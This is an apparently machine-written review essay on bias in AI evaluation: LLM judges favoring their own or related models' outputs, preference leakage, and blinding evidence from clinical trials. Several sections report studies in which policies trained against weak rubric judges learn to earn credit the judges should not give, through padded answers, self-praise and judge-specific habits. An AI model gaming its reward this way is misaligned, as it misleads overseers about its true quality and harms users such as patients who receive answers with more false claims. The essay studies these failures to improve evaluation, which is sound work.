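Preference leakage is easy to confuse with self-preference, a judge's tendency to score its own text above equally good text by others. An evaluator can avoid self-preference by never letting a model grade its own answers, but this doesn't prevent leakage, where the judge grades text from a student model.

The words "equally good" make self-preference hard to measure, because a judge that gives its own answers high marks may simply write better answers. Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Play Favorites*, dealt with this by collecting human scores for the same answers and fitting, in simplified form,

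judge's score = a + b × human score + s × own + f × family + error

where "own" is 1 if the judge wrote the answer and 0 otherwise, and "family" is 1 if a different model from the judge's family wrote it. The constants a and b allow for a judge that is more lenient than people or spreads its marks differently. What remains in s is self-preference, and f is the corresponding bias towards relatives.

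The study applied this method to nine models' answers to 596 prompts, with three human raters per answer. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet favored their own answers, two older Claude models hardly did, and Llama 3 8B marked its own answers down. GPT and Claude judges also favored answers from other models in their own families, while Llama and Mistral judges did not. The effects were small, around 0.02 when most average scores lay between 0.90 and 1.0, but the gap between GPT-4o's and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's scores was about the same size. The method assumes that people and judges otherwise share the same biases. If a judge favors long answers more than people do and also writes long answers, the method will count some of that preference for length as self-preference.

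Teja and colleagues found more uniform self-preference in newer measurements that adjusted for each model's ability and each judge's leniency. All eleven models favored themselves, by 2.6 points on average and by 12.9 for the smallest model. The judges were given the correct answers, so an answer key does not remove the bias when a model grades its own answers against it.

Earlier research had linked self-preference to models recognising their own text, but recognition does not seem to explain leakage. When the judges in Li and colleagues' study were asked whether a text came from their student, they were right 41 to 53 percent of the time, which is about chance. A small classifier trained to tell the three students' texts apart was 82 percent accurate, so the texts do differ in ways that the judges missed. Some of these differences are stylistic. In a later run with a newer Gemini judge,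 having another model rewrite the answers to remove their style reduced the GPT–Gemini score from 17.5 to 9.0 percent, and removing their formatting reduced it to 9.8 percent. The same changes reduced the LLaMA–Gemini score only from 18.8 to about 14.5 percent.

### One judge for training and a panel for scoring

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) studied models that train directly against a judge's scores, whereas the students above learned from a judge's writing or from a fixed set of its choices. Each prompt came with a rubric, a list of weighted criteria such as "Lists at least three symptoms". The judge marked each criterion as met or not, and the reward was the weighted share of criteria it marked as met.

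Researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on medical questions and, separately, on science questions. In each run, the training judge was either OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini or its more accurate GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, none of which was used in the training, graded the same answers with the same rubrics. On answers from the model before this training, GPT-4o-mini agreed with the panel's majority on 83 percent of medical criteria and 76 percent of science criteria, while GPT-OSS-120B agreed on 92 percent of both.

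The researchers compared the model's answers at checkpoints 25 training steps apart. A criterion is newly credited if the training judge marks it as met now but did not at the previous checkpoint. Then

exploitation rate = weight of newly credited criteria that all three panel judges reject / weight of all newly credited criteria

Under GPT-4o-mini, the panel unanimously rejected a growing share of what the model had just learned to get credit for. The rate rose from 39 to 65 percent in medicine and from 63 to 75 percent in science. Under GPT-OSS-120B, it stayed between 15 and 21 percent in medicine and between 19 and 28 percent in science, with no upward trend. Larger policies did not prevent the rise under GPT-4o-mini. For policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters, the medical rate again began near 39 percent and rose by about 25 points.

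The trend in this measure is more informative than its level. A judge that makes random errors will newly credit some criteria by accident, so the rate will be above zero even if the policy isn't exploiting the judge. The rate can also rise because real improvements become rarer. If the judge newly credits 200 equally weighted criteria at one checkpoint and the panel rejects 78, the rate is 39 percent. If the judge newly credits 100 at a later checkpoint and the panel rejects 65, the rate rises to 65 percent, even though there are fewer false credits.

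In the medical run with GPT-4o-mini as the training judge, the panel's average reward rose from 0.246 to 0.379 by step 250, then fell to 0.360 by step 450, while the training judge's score kept rising. Training against the weak judge improved the model by the panel's standard, but nearly all the improvement came in the first half. A developer who watched only the training judge's score would have had no reason to stop at step 250.

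The panel is also an imperfect reference. Mahmoud and colleagues compared the judges with medical and science experts on about 3,200 criteria in each field, using a measure that weights passes and fails equally and reaches 100 for perfect agreement. The panel's unanimous verdict scored 80.5 in medicine and 80.3 in science, GPT-OSS-120B scored 80.2 and 80.1, and GPT-4o-mini scored 76.3 and 74.5. These scores support ranking GPT-OSS-120B above GPT-4o-mini as a training judge. But GPT-OSS-120B matched the experts about as well as the panel did, so some of the credits that it gave in its training runs and the panel rejected may have been correct.

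As an outside check, the researchers scored the medical models on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with criteria written by physicians. The untrained model scored 0.214. The model trained under GPT-4o-mini peaked at 0.293 at step 200 and fell to 0.277 by step 450, losing about a fifth of its gain (the paper's text says a quarter). The model trained under GPT-OSS-120B reached 0.319 and finished at 0.316. Mahmoud and colleagues call HealthBench independent of their judges, but OpenAI made both training judges as well as GPT-4.1, which did the grading. Any bias these OpenAI models share would probably have raised both trained models' scores, which makes the decline under GPT-4o-mini, if anything, more convincing, but the size of the gains less certain.

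In the *Rubric Dropout* experiments, the two judges' scores diverged on research questions, as they had on medical answers. The score from the second judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, fell about 22 points from its peak while the training judge's score kept improving. The researchers argue that a fixed bias in either judge cannot explain this, because it would shift all of that judge's scores by the same amount and could not make one judge's scores fall while the other's rise. They acknowledge that this argument does not cover a second judge whose errors change as the answers change. For instance, if Claude disliked bulleted summaries for no good reason, its score would fall as the model used more of them.

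### A rubric that training and scoring share

The panel of Mahmoud and colleagues used the same rubrics as the training judges, so different rubrics cannot explain differences between the two sets of scores. But training and grading still overlap through the rubrics, which has the same effect as giving labelers and graders the same instructions.

To test this, the researchers took the medical model trained under the stronger judge and had the three panel members compare its answers with the untrained model's. The panel preferred the trained model on 85.8 percent of prompts when given the rubric, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4 percent without it. Without the rubric, their ratings on a 1-to-7 scale rose by 1.07 for completeness but fell by 0.85 for factual correctness, 1.10 for relevance, 2.91 for conciseness and 1.02 overall.

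The content of the rubrics is a likely reason. Criteria that reward an answer for including something carried 90 percent of the weight, and criteria that penalise errors or unwanted content carried less than 9 percent. A model can satisfy the first kind by adding material, and the average answer grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters over training. Longer answers contained more correct claims and more false ones.

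However, the prompt for the judges without the rubric told them to rate conciseness, count false claims, and score a short, accurate answer above a long one with several errors. These instructions clearly favor the untrained model's shorter answers. Simply asking which answer was better might have produced a closer result. So the experiment shows that the verdict depends heavily on the criteria. It also gives some reason to prefer these judges' criteria, since few patients would accept more false claims for more complete coverage.

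The HealthBench check used new questions, new criteria and a new judge, but it still rewarded the same sort of answer as the training, which makes it a weaker check. Its criteria also give most of their weight, 76 percent, to things an answer should include. On HealthBench questions, the trained model's score rose by almost half, while its overall rating from judges without the criteria fell slightly, from 4.64 to 4.41.

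### Regrading the same answers

Liu and colleagues also trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model against rubrics, using various judges. Following common practice, they scored the results on HealthBench with GPT-4o-mini, one of their training judges. To see whether this mattered, they had GLM-5.3-Flash, an unrelated model, regrade the saved answers to the 3,931 prompts under the same criteria.

| Training judge | Scored by GPT-4o-mini | Scored by GLM-5.3-Flash | Fall |
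|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 with GPT-4o-mini | 36.35 | 35.45 | 0.90 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite with DeepSeek-V3.1 | 34.68 | 32.18 | 2.50 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 33.89 | 30.80 | 3.09 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 33.81 | 33.15 | 0.66 |
| GPT-4o | 33.54 | 28.47 | 5.07 |
| Qwen3-235B | 30.95 | 29.00 | 1.95 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 29.64 | 28.45 | 1.19 |

GPT-4o-mini scored the policy it had trained 0.08 points above the one DeepSeek had trained, effectively a tie, while GLM scored it 2.35 points below. The difference, 0.08 − (−2.35) = 2.43 points, is an estimate of how much GPT-4o-mini favors its own policy over DeepSeek's, relative to GLM. For comparison, GPT-4o-mini scored its own policy 8.2 points above the untrained model. Both judges scored the same answers, so neither luck in training nor easier prompts can explain the difference between their results. But GLM's scoring may itself favor the DeepSeek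 policy, and checking this would require a third judge.

Overlap between the training and evaluation judges does not explain the whole table. The policy trained by GPT-4o lost the most points, although GPT-4o is only related to the evaluation judge, and Li and colleagues found less leakage between related models than within a single model. The policy in the first row got part of its reward from GPT-4o-mini and lost less than a point.

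GPT-4o-mini's leniency may account for some of this. In four other runs, Liu and colleagues had both GPT-4o-mini and a newer DeepSeek model rate 25,600 answers. The two disagreed strongly on about a quarter of the answers, and GPT-4o-mini gave the higher rating in 99.6 percent of those cases. One rubric required a clear statement that a child's refusal to donate bone marrow should not be overridden. GPT-4o-mini gave 4.99 out of 5 to an answer that argued overriding it could be justified, while the DeepSeek model gave the same answer 1.96. Overlooking violations helps whichever policy commits the most, so it can change a ranking in a way that equal leniency toward every policy would not.

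Mahmoud and colleagues also used GPT-4o-mini as their weak training judge, and *Rubric Dropout* used it as its training judge. Much of the recent evidence against cheap judges therefore concerns one old model, and newer judges at the same price may be harder to exploit.

### Gains that survived another judge

In the same regrading, the policy in the first row still beat the best policy trained by a single judge, by 2.46 points under GPT-4o-mini and 2.30 under GLM. Its two training judges rated every answer, the reward gave more weight to whichever judge was more certain, and training ignored answers on which the two differed widely. Excluding those answers should limit how much the policy learns of either judge's individual preferences. Yet the Gemini–DeepSeek policy used the same kind of filter, and it fell 2.50 points and dropped behind the policy trained by DeepSeek alone. On a multiple-choice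 science test with an answer key, the best two-judge policy's lead over single-judge training was too small to distinguish from chance.

The overlap is much greater in *ActReview* (Ma, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), which trained an 8-billion-parameter model to find weaknesses in research papers and suggest revisions. GPT-5.4 rewrote the training examples, created the rubrics, scored most of the rubric items and then compared the finished model with eight competitors. The researchers acknowledge that this could bias the results. Pairs of graduate-level annotators also compared outputs on 200 of the 1,000 test items, without knowing which model had written each output.

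Human annotators and GPT-5.4 gave the trained model about the same overall win rate. Averaged across the eight competitors and two tasks, it was 59.5 percent with GPT-5.4 as judge and 60.8 percent with people. Individual comparisons differed by up to 5 points in either direction, which is roughly what chance would produce with 200 items. Against GPT-5.1, people favored the trained model more than GPT-5.4 did on both tasks, perhaps because GPT-5.4's bias toward a related model partly cancelled its bias toward the model it had helped train. However, people rated the trained model's diagnoses only as technically accurate as GPT-5.1's, so the gains were mainly in how specific and usable the comments were.

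In *Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent*, Lumer, Sen and colleagues (2026) improved a system that writes reports with citations. They changed its prompts but not the model. OpenAI models ran the system, rewrote the prompts and judged the results. On 500 questions about new topics, the average reward rose from 0.702 to 0.781. When Claude Opus 4.8 rescored 12 of the tasks, the gain was 0.129, compared with 0.069 from the original judges on the same 12. Twelve tasks are too few to read much into the larger figure, but there is no sign that the gain depended on OpenAI's judges.

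These cases differ in too many ways to isolate what protected them, but the quality of the judge is the best-supported explanation, because Mahmoud and colleagues varied it while keeping everything else the same. Lumer and colleagues found something similar on a small scale. When their judge gave only coarse ratings or a single overall number, the gain under that judge exceeded the gain under a common reference judge by 0.06 to 0.07, compared with 0.04 when it gave detailed feedback.

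It probably also helps if the reward depends on facts outside the judge. The citation reward included a mechanical check that each cited page existed, and the score on this check rose from 0.83 to 0.91, which the judge's preferences could not have caused. Ma and colleagues based their training examples on real authors' replies to reviewers, so the model did not learn only from GPT-5.4's judgments. Light optimisation may also help, as the theory of selection against a biased score would predict. Lumer and colleagues tried only seven versions of their prompts, whereas the policies that exploited GPT-4o-mini trained for hundreds of steps.

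Each of these checks changed the judge but kept the criteria. Claude applied the same reward definition as the OpenAI judges, GLM used the same HealthBench criteria as GPT-4o-mini, and the annotators answered the same questions as GPT-5.4. The model that Mahmoud and colleagues trained under their stronger judge would have passed such a check, because the panel's scores rose along with the training judge's. It failed only when the panel scored it without the rubric.

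A gain can also persist under a second judge because that judge has the same bias as the first. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) tested this with biases they had added deliberately, in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. In one run on instruction-following tasks, a model earned a bonus whenever its answer praised itself. It scored 23.7 on a separate instruction-following test, while a model trained without the bonus scored 33.3. On ArenaHard, which used a different AI judge, the self-praising model scored higher, 10.5 to 8.5. The researchers suspect that the habits it had learned also appealed to that judge. When they repeated the experiment with medical training, the self-praising model did worse on both tests, so the ArenaHard judge detected the problem in this model after missing it in the first.

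## Assessor bias in medical trials

An evaluator can learn how far graders' biases inflate a result by having other graders score the same material. AI researchers have done this only a few times, mostly with AI judges. Medical researchers have more experience with it, because many clinical trials depend on an assessor's opinion of whether a patient has improved. In a randomised trial, patients are assigned at random to the treatment under study or a comparison treatment, and an assessor then records how each patient has fared. An assessor who knows which treatment each patient received may see more improvement in those who got the promising one. In careful trials, researchers therefore blind the assessors by hiding this information from them.

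### The same patients, assessed twice

The strongest evidence comes from trials in which blinded and unblinded assessors examined the same patients. *The impact of blinding on the results of a randomized … clinical trial* (Noseworthy, Ebers and colleagues, 1994) describes an often-cited Canadian trial of treatments for multiple sclerosis. One group of patients received cyclophosphamide and prednisone. Another received the same two drugs plus weekly plasma exchange, a procedure that replaces the liquid part of the blood. A third received sham plasma exchange and placebo medication. Two neurologists examined every patient at each assessment, and only one knew the patient's treatment.

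Plasma exchange had a significant benefit when judged by unblinded neurologists, but neither treatment was better than placebo when judged by blinded ones. Both groups assessed the same patients, so differences between patients cannot explain the discrepancy. However, Hróbjartsson, Thomsen and colleagues (2012) point out in *Observer bias in randomised clinical trials with binary outcomes* that it appeared only at some time points and for only one of the two treatments. They suspected that the case was atypical, so they looked for every randomised trial in which blinded and unblinded assessors had judged the same yes-or-no outcome, such as whether a wound had healed.

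They found 25 such trials and obtained usable results for 21 of them, with 4,391 patients. For each trial, they computed the odds ratio twice. The odds of failure in a group are the number of patients whose treatment failed divided by the number whose treatment succeeded, and

odds ratio = odds of failure with the treatment / odds of failure with the comparison

so a value below 1 favors the treatment. They then compared the two kinds of assessor with

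ratio of odds ratios = odds ratio from unblinded assessors / odds ratio from blinded assessors

A value below 1 means that the unblinded assessors made the treatment look better.

Suppose a trial has 100 patients in each group. Blinded assessors record 40 failures with the treatment and 50 with the comparison, which gives an odds ratio of (40/60) / (50/50), or 0.67. Unblinded assessors agree about the comparison group but record only 30 failures with the treatment, so their odds ratio is 0.43. Dividing the second odds ratio by the first gives 0.64. The unblinded assessors judged 10 of the 200 patients differently, which doubled the apparent benefit from 10 fewer failures per 100 patients to 20.

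The average ratio across the 21 real trials was also 0.64, with a 95 percent interval of 0.43 to 0.96. The unblinded assessors were more favorable to the treatment in 15 trials. Individual trials ranged from 0.02 to 14.4, so in some the unblinded assessors were much less favorable to the treatment. Small trials produce extreme ratios by chance, but an assessor who worries about favoring a treatment may also overcorrect. The true average might be somewhat closer to 1 than 0.64, since it was 0.76, with an interval of 0.61 to 0.94, in the 12 trials where the researchers could match the two verdicts patient by patient.

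### How a few verdicts change a result

The unblinded assessors were more lenient towards both groups, but not equally so. Across the 21 trials, they recorded 421 failures among treated patients where blinded assessors recorded 649, a reduction of 35 percent. In the comparison groups they recorded 563 where blinded assessors recorded 686, a reduction of 18 percent. If they had overlooked the same share of failures in both groups, the treatment's relative risk of failure would have stayed the same. As it was, their leniency multiplied it by

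(421/649) / (563/686) = 0.79

which is close to the 0.78 that Hróbjartsson and colleagues obtained by averaging trial by trial.

Blinded and unblinded assessors gave the same verdict on a median of 78 percent of patients in the 12 matched trials. Most of their disagreements probably had little effect on the comparison between treatments, since random errors in both directions tend to cancel. Reversing the unblinded verdict on a median of 3 percent of patients per trial would have removed the whole difference between the two odds ratios. But the assessors disagreed on a median of 28 percent of patients in the treatment groups and 16 percent in the comparison groups. An overall agreement rate doesn't show that imbalance, so even a high rate is weak evidence that the assessments are unbiased.

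The reviewers expected more bias where outcomes depended more on judgment. The ratio was 0.55 for the most subjective outcomes and 0.93 for moderately subjective ones, which fits that expectation, but chance could easily explain the trend. They also found no clear link between bias and the assessor's involvement in the trial, which they used as a rough sign of how much the assessor wanted the treatment to work. With 21 trials, they could have missed a real effect in either case.

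### Rating scales and waiting times

The same researchers applied the method to rating-scale scores in *Observer bias in randomized clinical trials with measurement scale outcomes* (2013). The review covered 24 trials, according to Medical Xpress's *Clinical trials with nonblinded outcome assessors have high observer bias* (2013). Trials use many scales, so reviewers divide the difference between two groups' average scores by the standard deviation, which measures how much patients' scores vary. Page, Higgins and colleagues (2016) report a result of −0.23, with an interval of −0.40 to −0.06, in *Empirical Evidence of Study Design Biases in Randomized Trials*. On a depression scale with a standard deviation of 10 points, unblinded assessors would add 2.3 points to the treatment's apparent benefit.

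This bias is about as large as in the yes-or-no trials. Page and colleagues convert standardised differences to log odds ratios by multiplying them by π/√3, or 1.814, which turns −0.23 into a ratio of odds ratios of 0.66, with an interval of 0.48 to 0.90.

In *Observer bias in randomized clinical trials with time-to-event outcomes* (2014), Hróbjartsson's group studied trials that record how long patients go before some event, such as a relapse. These trials report a hazard ratio, which compares the rates of the event in the trial's two arms. The hazard ratio from unblinded assessors divided by the one from blinded assessors averaged 0.73, with an interval of 0.57 to 0.93.

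That figure leaves out a set of trials that pointed the other way. They compared tablets with an intravenous form of the same drug for an eye infection, and their ratio was 1.33, with an interval of 0.98 to 1.82. The tablet was the new treatment, and assessors may have expected the intravenous form to work better. If so, knowing which treatment a patient received biases assessors towards the one they expect to work better, which may not be the new one. This explanation is a guess, and the result may be due to chance, but it is a reason not to correct every unblinded trial by the same amount.

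### Comparing whole trials

Researchers rarely pay for both blinded and unblinded assessors in the same trial, so most research on blinding has compared trials with blinded assessors to other trials without them. These studies start with published meta-analyses, each combining several trials of the same treatment for the same condition. Within each meta-analysis, researchers divide the odds ratio from the unblinded trials by the odds ratio from the blinded ones, then average the results over many meta-analyses.

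Page and colleagues pooled four studies of this kind and found a ratio of 1.01, which suggests no bias. But these studies mixed subjective outcomes with objective ones such as death, where an assessor has little room for error. Averaging the two could have masked a bias in the subjective outcomes.

Moustgaard, Clayton and colleagues (2020) tested this in *Impact of blinding on estimated treatment effects in randomised clinical trials*, known as the MetaBLIND study. They took 142 meta-analyses from the Cochrane Database, a large collection of systematic reviews, and read the reports of the 1,153 trials to establish who had been blinded. To isolate assessors' bias, they used only the 46 meta-analyses of subjective outcomes reported by an observer, and the ratio was again 1.01. The ratios were 0.94 for outcomes of low subjectivity, 1.05 for moderate and 1.10 for high. Bias that grew with subjectivity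 would have produced the opposite order, although the intervals are too wide to show any trend. Mixing in objective outcomes therefore cannot be the main reason that comparisons between trials found so little bias.

Two later reviews covered both kinds of evidence. *The impact of blinding on trial results* (Pitre, Kirsh and colleagues, 2023) combined 47 studies and rated how certain each conclusion was. *Compelling evidence from meta-epidemiological studies demonstrates overestimation of effects in randomized trials* (Wang, Parpia and colleagues, 2024) combined 41 studies.

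| Source | What it compares | Trials | Ratio of odds ratios (95% interval) | Certainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hróbjartsson and colleagues | Assessors within trials | 21 | 0.64 (0.43–0.96) | not rated |
| Pitre and colleagues | Assessors within trials | 83 | 0.86 (0.81–0.92) | moderate |
| Pitre and colleagues | Different trials | 1,579 | 0.82 (0.71–0.96) | low |
| Pitre and colleagues | Different trials, adjusted | 397 | 1.04 (0.88–1.22) | very low |
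| Moustgaard and colleagues | Different trials | 397 | 1.01 (0.86–1.18) | not rated |

The adjusted figure of 1.04 comes from a single study with 46 meta-analyses and 397 trials, the same numbers as in MetaBLIND's analysis of assessors, so it does not separately confirm MetaBLIND. Wang, Parpia and colleagues estimated the ratio for subjective outcomes at 0.69, with an interval of 0.51 to 0.93, and rated the evidence as high certainty.

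The difference between "moderate" and "high" is smaller than it looks. Pitre and colleagues decided that a ratio had to be 0.90 or lower to matter in practice, and they marked down any estimate whose interval crossed that line. The upper end of their within-trial interval is 0.92, which is above 0.90 but still below 1, so their doubt was about whether the bias is large enough to matter rather than whether it exists.

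### Why the two kinds of evidence disagree

One difficulty in comparing whole trials is that those with blinded assessors differ in other ways too. In MetaBLIND, the odds that a trial had properly concealed which treatment the next patient would get were three times as high if its assessors were blinded. Poor concealment tends to exaggerate a treatment's benefit, so this difference should have made unblinded trials look more biased. A bias could be hidden only if unblinded trials also had some feature that reduces the measured benefit. Moustgaard and colleagues suggest that this might be true of trials run under everyday conditions, which admit a broad range of patients and do little to make them keep to the treatment. Those conditions could lead both to smaller effects and to less blinding.

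Errors in classifying trials would also pull the ratio towards 1. Reviewers often have to infer from a vague report whether assessors were blinded. *Assessing risk of bias judgments for blinding of outcome assessors in Cochrane reviews* reports that 22 percent of 8,656 such judgments did not follow Cochrane's handbook. Moustgaard and colleagues used Cochrane's judgments only to pick candidates, then checked the trials themselves. They found that 100 of the 289 meta-analyses that had seemed to contain both blinded and unblinded trials did not. Their classification still relied on assumptions, for instance that a trial had not blinded anyone if its report never mentioned blinding or a placebo.

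Misclassification alone is unlikely to account for the gap. Suppose the true ratio is 0.64 and the researchers put one in five trials from each category into the other. The difference between the categories on the logarithmic scale shrinks to 60 percent of its true size, and the measured ratio becomes 0.77, still well below 0.86, the lower end of MetaBLIND's interval.

Differences between the trials themselves probably explain more. Of the 21 trials with both kinds of assessor, 15 studied surgery or another procedure, whereas only one of MetaBLIND's 46 meta-analyses concerned surgery and more than half concerned drugs. Investigators may also be more likely to pay for a second set of assessors when they expect bias. And the between-trial comparison includes only meta-analyses with both blinded and unblinded trials, which excludes fields where everyone considers blinding essential. Moustgaard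 and colleagues add that reviewers may be more willing to combine the two kinds of trial when their results look alike.

The disagreement is also partly statistical. A ratio of 0.88, for example, lies inside the intervals of MetaBLIND and all three reviews by Hróbjartsson's group, if the ratio of hazard ratios is treated as comparable. Because the within-trial evidence holds the patients constant, it is better for establishing that knowing the treatment biases assessors, but it is worse for estimating how much bias a typical unblinded trial contains. The average could be considerably smaller than 36 percent. Moustgaard and colleagues did not expect their result, and they still recommend blinding wherever feasible.

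### Blinding in practice

Medical trials use blinding less than the rules call for. *Blinded Outcome Assessment Was Infrequently Used and Poorly Reported in Open Trials* (Kahan, Rehal and Cro, 2015) examined trials that four leading medical journals published in 2010. In an open trial, at least some of the people involved, such as the patients or their doctors, know which treatment each patient receives. Of 125 open trials whose main outcome needed an assessor, only 26 percent reported that the assessor was blinded. Another 51 percent did not report whether the assessor was blinded, so the true share may be higher.

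Whether open trials reported blinding the assessor depended far more on who the assessor was than on what was assessed. They reported blinding in 71 percent of cases when the assessor had no other role in the patient's care, but in only 24 percent when the assessor was a doctor or carer. Only 17 percent of open trials used an independent assessor. Kahan and colleagues argue that most could have done so, for example by sending photographs or recordings to someone outside the clinic.

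More recent trials of psychological treatments do better. O'Keeffe (2026), in *Blinding outcome assessors in randomised controlled trials of psychological interventions*, reviewed 52 trials from 2023 and 2024 in six leading journals and found that 85 percent reported blinded assessors, including all 18 that relied on an assessor's own rating. The two reviews covered different fields, so this does not show that medicine as a whole has improved. In half of the 52 trials, the main outcome was a questionnaire that patients filled in. Patients usually know whether they received the therapy, so their expectations can affect their answers even if the person collecting the questionnaire is blinded.

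Keeping assessors blinded takes work because patients may reveal which group they are in, for example by mentioning an idea from therapy. Some of O'Keeffe's trials housed assessors and therapists in different places, and 11 had procedures for when an assessor learned a patient's group, usually switching to another assessor. Two recorded the interviews so that a new assessor could rate them again after the team had removed any clues to the treatment. Some trials also asked assessors to guess each patient's treatment to check the blinding.

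### Central committees

Large trials sometimes send reported outcomes to an adjudication committee, usually a group of clinical experts who have no part in the patients' care. The committee can be blinded even when the treating doctors cannot. Kahan and colleagues cite an earlier finding that trials at high risk of biased assessment, which most need this safeguard, were no more likely to have a committee than trials at low risk.

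Hróbjartsson and colleagues left trials with blinded adjudication committees out of their 2012 review because the committee's verdict is often not independent of the unblinded one. Its members may know what the local doctor decided, or they may review only the events that local doctors have reported. Suppose a committee reviews only reported events in a trial with two groups of equal size, and 100 patients in each group have a heart attack, so the treatment has no effect. The local doctors, who know the treatments, report 70 of the heart attacks in the treatment group and 90 in the comparison group. The committee examines all 160 reports and correctly confirms every one, but the trial still shows 22 percent fewer heart attacks with the treatment. To find the 40 unreported heart attacks, the committee would also have to examine patients with no reported event.

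The same problem can arise wherever someone with a bias decides what an independent reviewer sees. If a developer asks outside experts to check only the answers its graders marked as wrong, the experts can correct unfair rejections but will never see the errors the graders approved.

### When a test helps define the diagnosis

Observer bias concerns what assessors know about a patient's treatment. Medicine's closest parallel to grader overlap is incorporation bias, which is found in research on diagnostic tests. Researchers measure a test's accuracy by comparing its results with a reference standard, the best available judgment of who has the disease. Incorporation bias occurs when the test result helps determine that judgment.

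Suppose 200 of 1,000 patients have a disease. A new test detects 140 of them, a sensitivity of 70 percent, and correctly clears 720 of the 800 healthy patients, a specificity of 90 percent. A panel of doctors makes the reference diagnosis. The panel would be right about every patient if it didn't see the test result. But it does see the result, and when the test contradicts the other evidence, the panel sides with the test half the time. So it diagnoses 30 of the 60 missed patients as healthy and 40 of the 80 healthy patients who tested positive as ill.

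The panel now counts 210 patients as ill, and the test was positive for 180 of them, an apparent sensitivity of 86 percent. It counts the other 790 as healthy, and the test was negative for 750 of them, an apparent specificity of 95 percent. The test is no better than before, but the panel now counts 70 of the test's errors as correct answers, and if the panel always followed the test, the test would look perfect.

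AI evaluation can have almost exactly the same problem. If graders read a model's explanation before deciding what the right answer is, the explanation can change the standard the model has to meet. The same happens when an AI system drafts the answer key and people only correct it. The remedy, as in a diagnostic study, is to settle the reference answer before anyone sees the output being tested.

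Grader overlap can arise even when the reference diagnosis is made without the system's output. Suppose a hospital trains an AI system to find tumours on scans, using labels from three radiologists who tend to mistake a certain harmless shadow for a tumour. The system learns to flag the shadow. The same radiologists then set the reference diagnoses for a new set of scans without seeing the system's output, and they flag the shadow again. Because their error is in both the training labels and the reference diagnoses, the system scores well for repeating it.

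Three other radiologists would expose the mistake only if it were specific to the original group. If it were a bias common among radiologists, the hospital would need to check their judgments against tissue samples or the patients' later health.

### What applies to graders of AI models

Evaluators can use the design of the within-trial studies directly by giving the same saved outputs to two sets of graders, as Liu and colleagues did with AI judges. Any systematic difference in scores must then come from the graders or their instructions. The two evaluations of WebGPT were more like a comparison between trials, since both the graders and the opponent changed. The dispute over MetaBLIND suggests that a survey of published win rates would settle little. Developers who hire independent graders probably use different models, baselines and prompts from those who don't, and these differences could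 hide or mimic the effect of overlap.

The finding that a few verdicts can create most of a bias matters when two models are closely matched. If graders' shared taste had turned losses into wins on 24 prompts, or 3 percent of Cohere's roughly 800 comparisons with GPT-4o, the win rate without that taste would have been 47.4 percent instead of 50.4. Two sets of graders could disagree on that many prompts and still have high overall agreement.

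The size of the medical effect does not carry over to model grading. Hróbjartsson and colleagues measured the bias of assessors who know which treatment was given and hope it works. A grader who trained a model can be fully blinded to which model wrote an answer and still favor it, because the bias is a response to the answer itself. In the household-repair example, graders who like to see the question restated favor answers that restate it, whichever model wrote them. The ratio of 0.64 therefore cannot be used to estimate the size of a home advantage, and blinding the graders does not rule one out.

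A closer medical comparison would be a therapy that taught patients to describe their moods in words that score well on a rating scale. Blinded assessors would record an improvement even if the patients felt no better. Few treatments are developed this way. In a drug trial, assessors' bias affects only how they interpret what they see, because the drug's chemistry does not adapt to them. The effect of a small bias can grow in feedback training because the model adapts to its labelers.

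## Blinding the graders of AI outputs

A labeler who knows which answers came from the model they helped train may want that model to win, or may expect it to. Blinding addresses this bias and takes little effort when the outputs are saved text. Monaghan, Agudelo and colleagues (2021), in *Blinding in Clinical Trials*, treat blinding as a matter of degree, since researchers can also hide facts other than the treatment, such as the purpose of the trial.

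### What to hide and how

| Hidden from graders | How | Bias addressed |
|---|---|---|
| Which model wrote the output | Strip names and other markers, match format and length | Favoring a particular model or company |
| Which version is newer | Randomise the order, mix versions within each batch | Expecting the newer version to be better |
| The study's hypothesis | Use neutral instructions that don't mention the method under test | Looking for the expected improvement |
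| Other graders' scores | Collect each score before any discussion | Moving towards a score already given |

If graders prefer whichever answer comes first, random order also keeps that preference from favoring one model over the other. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) had AI judges rank eight answers to each medical question, and gave every judge the answers in a different random order. Correcting for the estimated effect of each position on the rankings left their main result unchanged.

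Mixing versions within a batch matters because graders' standards can drift. If graders score the old version one week and the new version the next, a change in their standards will look like a difference between the versions. For *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks* (2025), Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer put 30 human articles and 30 AI articles in each batch, matched them by title and approximate length, and did not tell readers that the articles came in pairs.

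Some markers are in the answers themselves. Chatbot Arena discards votes if a model reveals its identity, as Singh and colleagues note.

Seeing an earlier score can influence even experts. In *Blinded, randomized trial of sonographer versus AI cardiac function assessment*, He, Kwan and colleagues (2023) gave cardiologists 3,495 heart scans, each with an initial estimate of the percentage of its blood the heart pumps out per beat. On average, the cardiologists' final figures differed by 3 to 4 percentage points from the estimate they had seen, and by 6 to 7 from an earlier cardiologist's independent figure. The researchers attribute this to anchoring, the tendency to stay close to a number already seen.

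Matching length and format can remove part of the improvement being measured. If the trained model writes longer answers because they are more complete, cutting them to the baseline's length removes some of that extra content. WebGPT's graders similarly lost information when they had to judge answers without citations. An evaluator can have some graders score the original outputs and others the matched ones, but a difference between the results could come from either lost content or better blinding.

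### What a label does to ratings

Blinding helps more when graders react more strongly to knowing the source. Haverals and Martin (2025) measured this reaction in *The human-authorship halo*, using 30 passages from Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style*, which retells one short anecdote in many styles. GPT-4 wrote its own version in each style, and 556 people and 13 AI models chose which of two passages fitted the style better. Some saw no authorship labels and a task that never mentioned AI, some saw correct labels, and some saw swapped labels. The table gives the percentage of choices that favored the AI passage.

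| Graders | No labels | Correct labels | Swapped labels | Swapped minus correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 55.3 | 47.8 | 61.5 | 13.7 |
| AI models | 49.4 | 29.8 | 64.1 | 34.3 |

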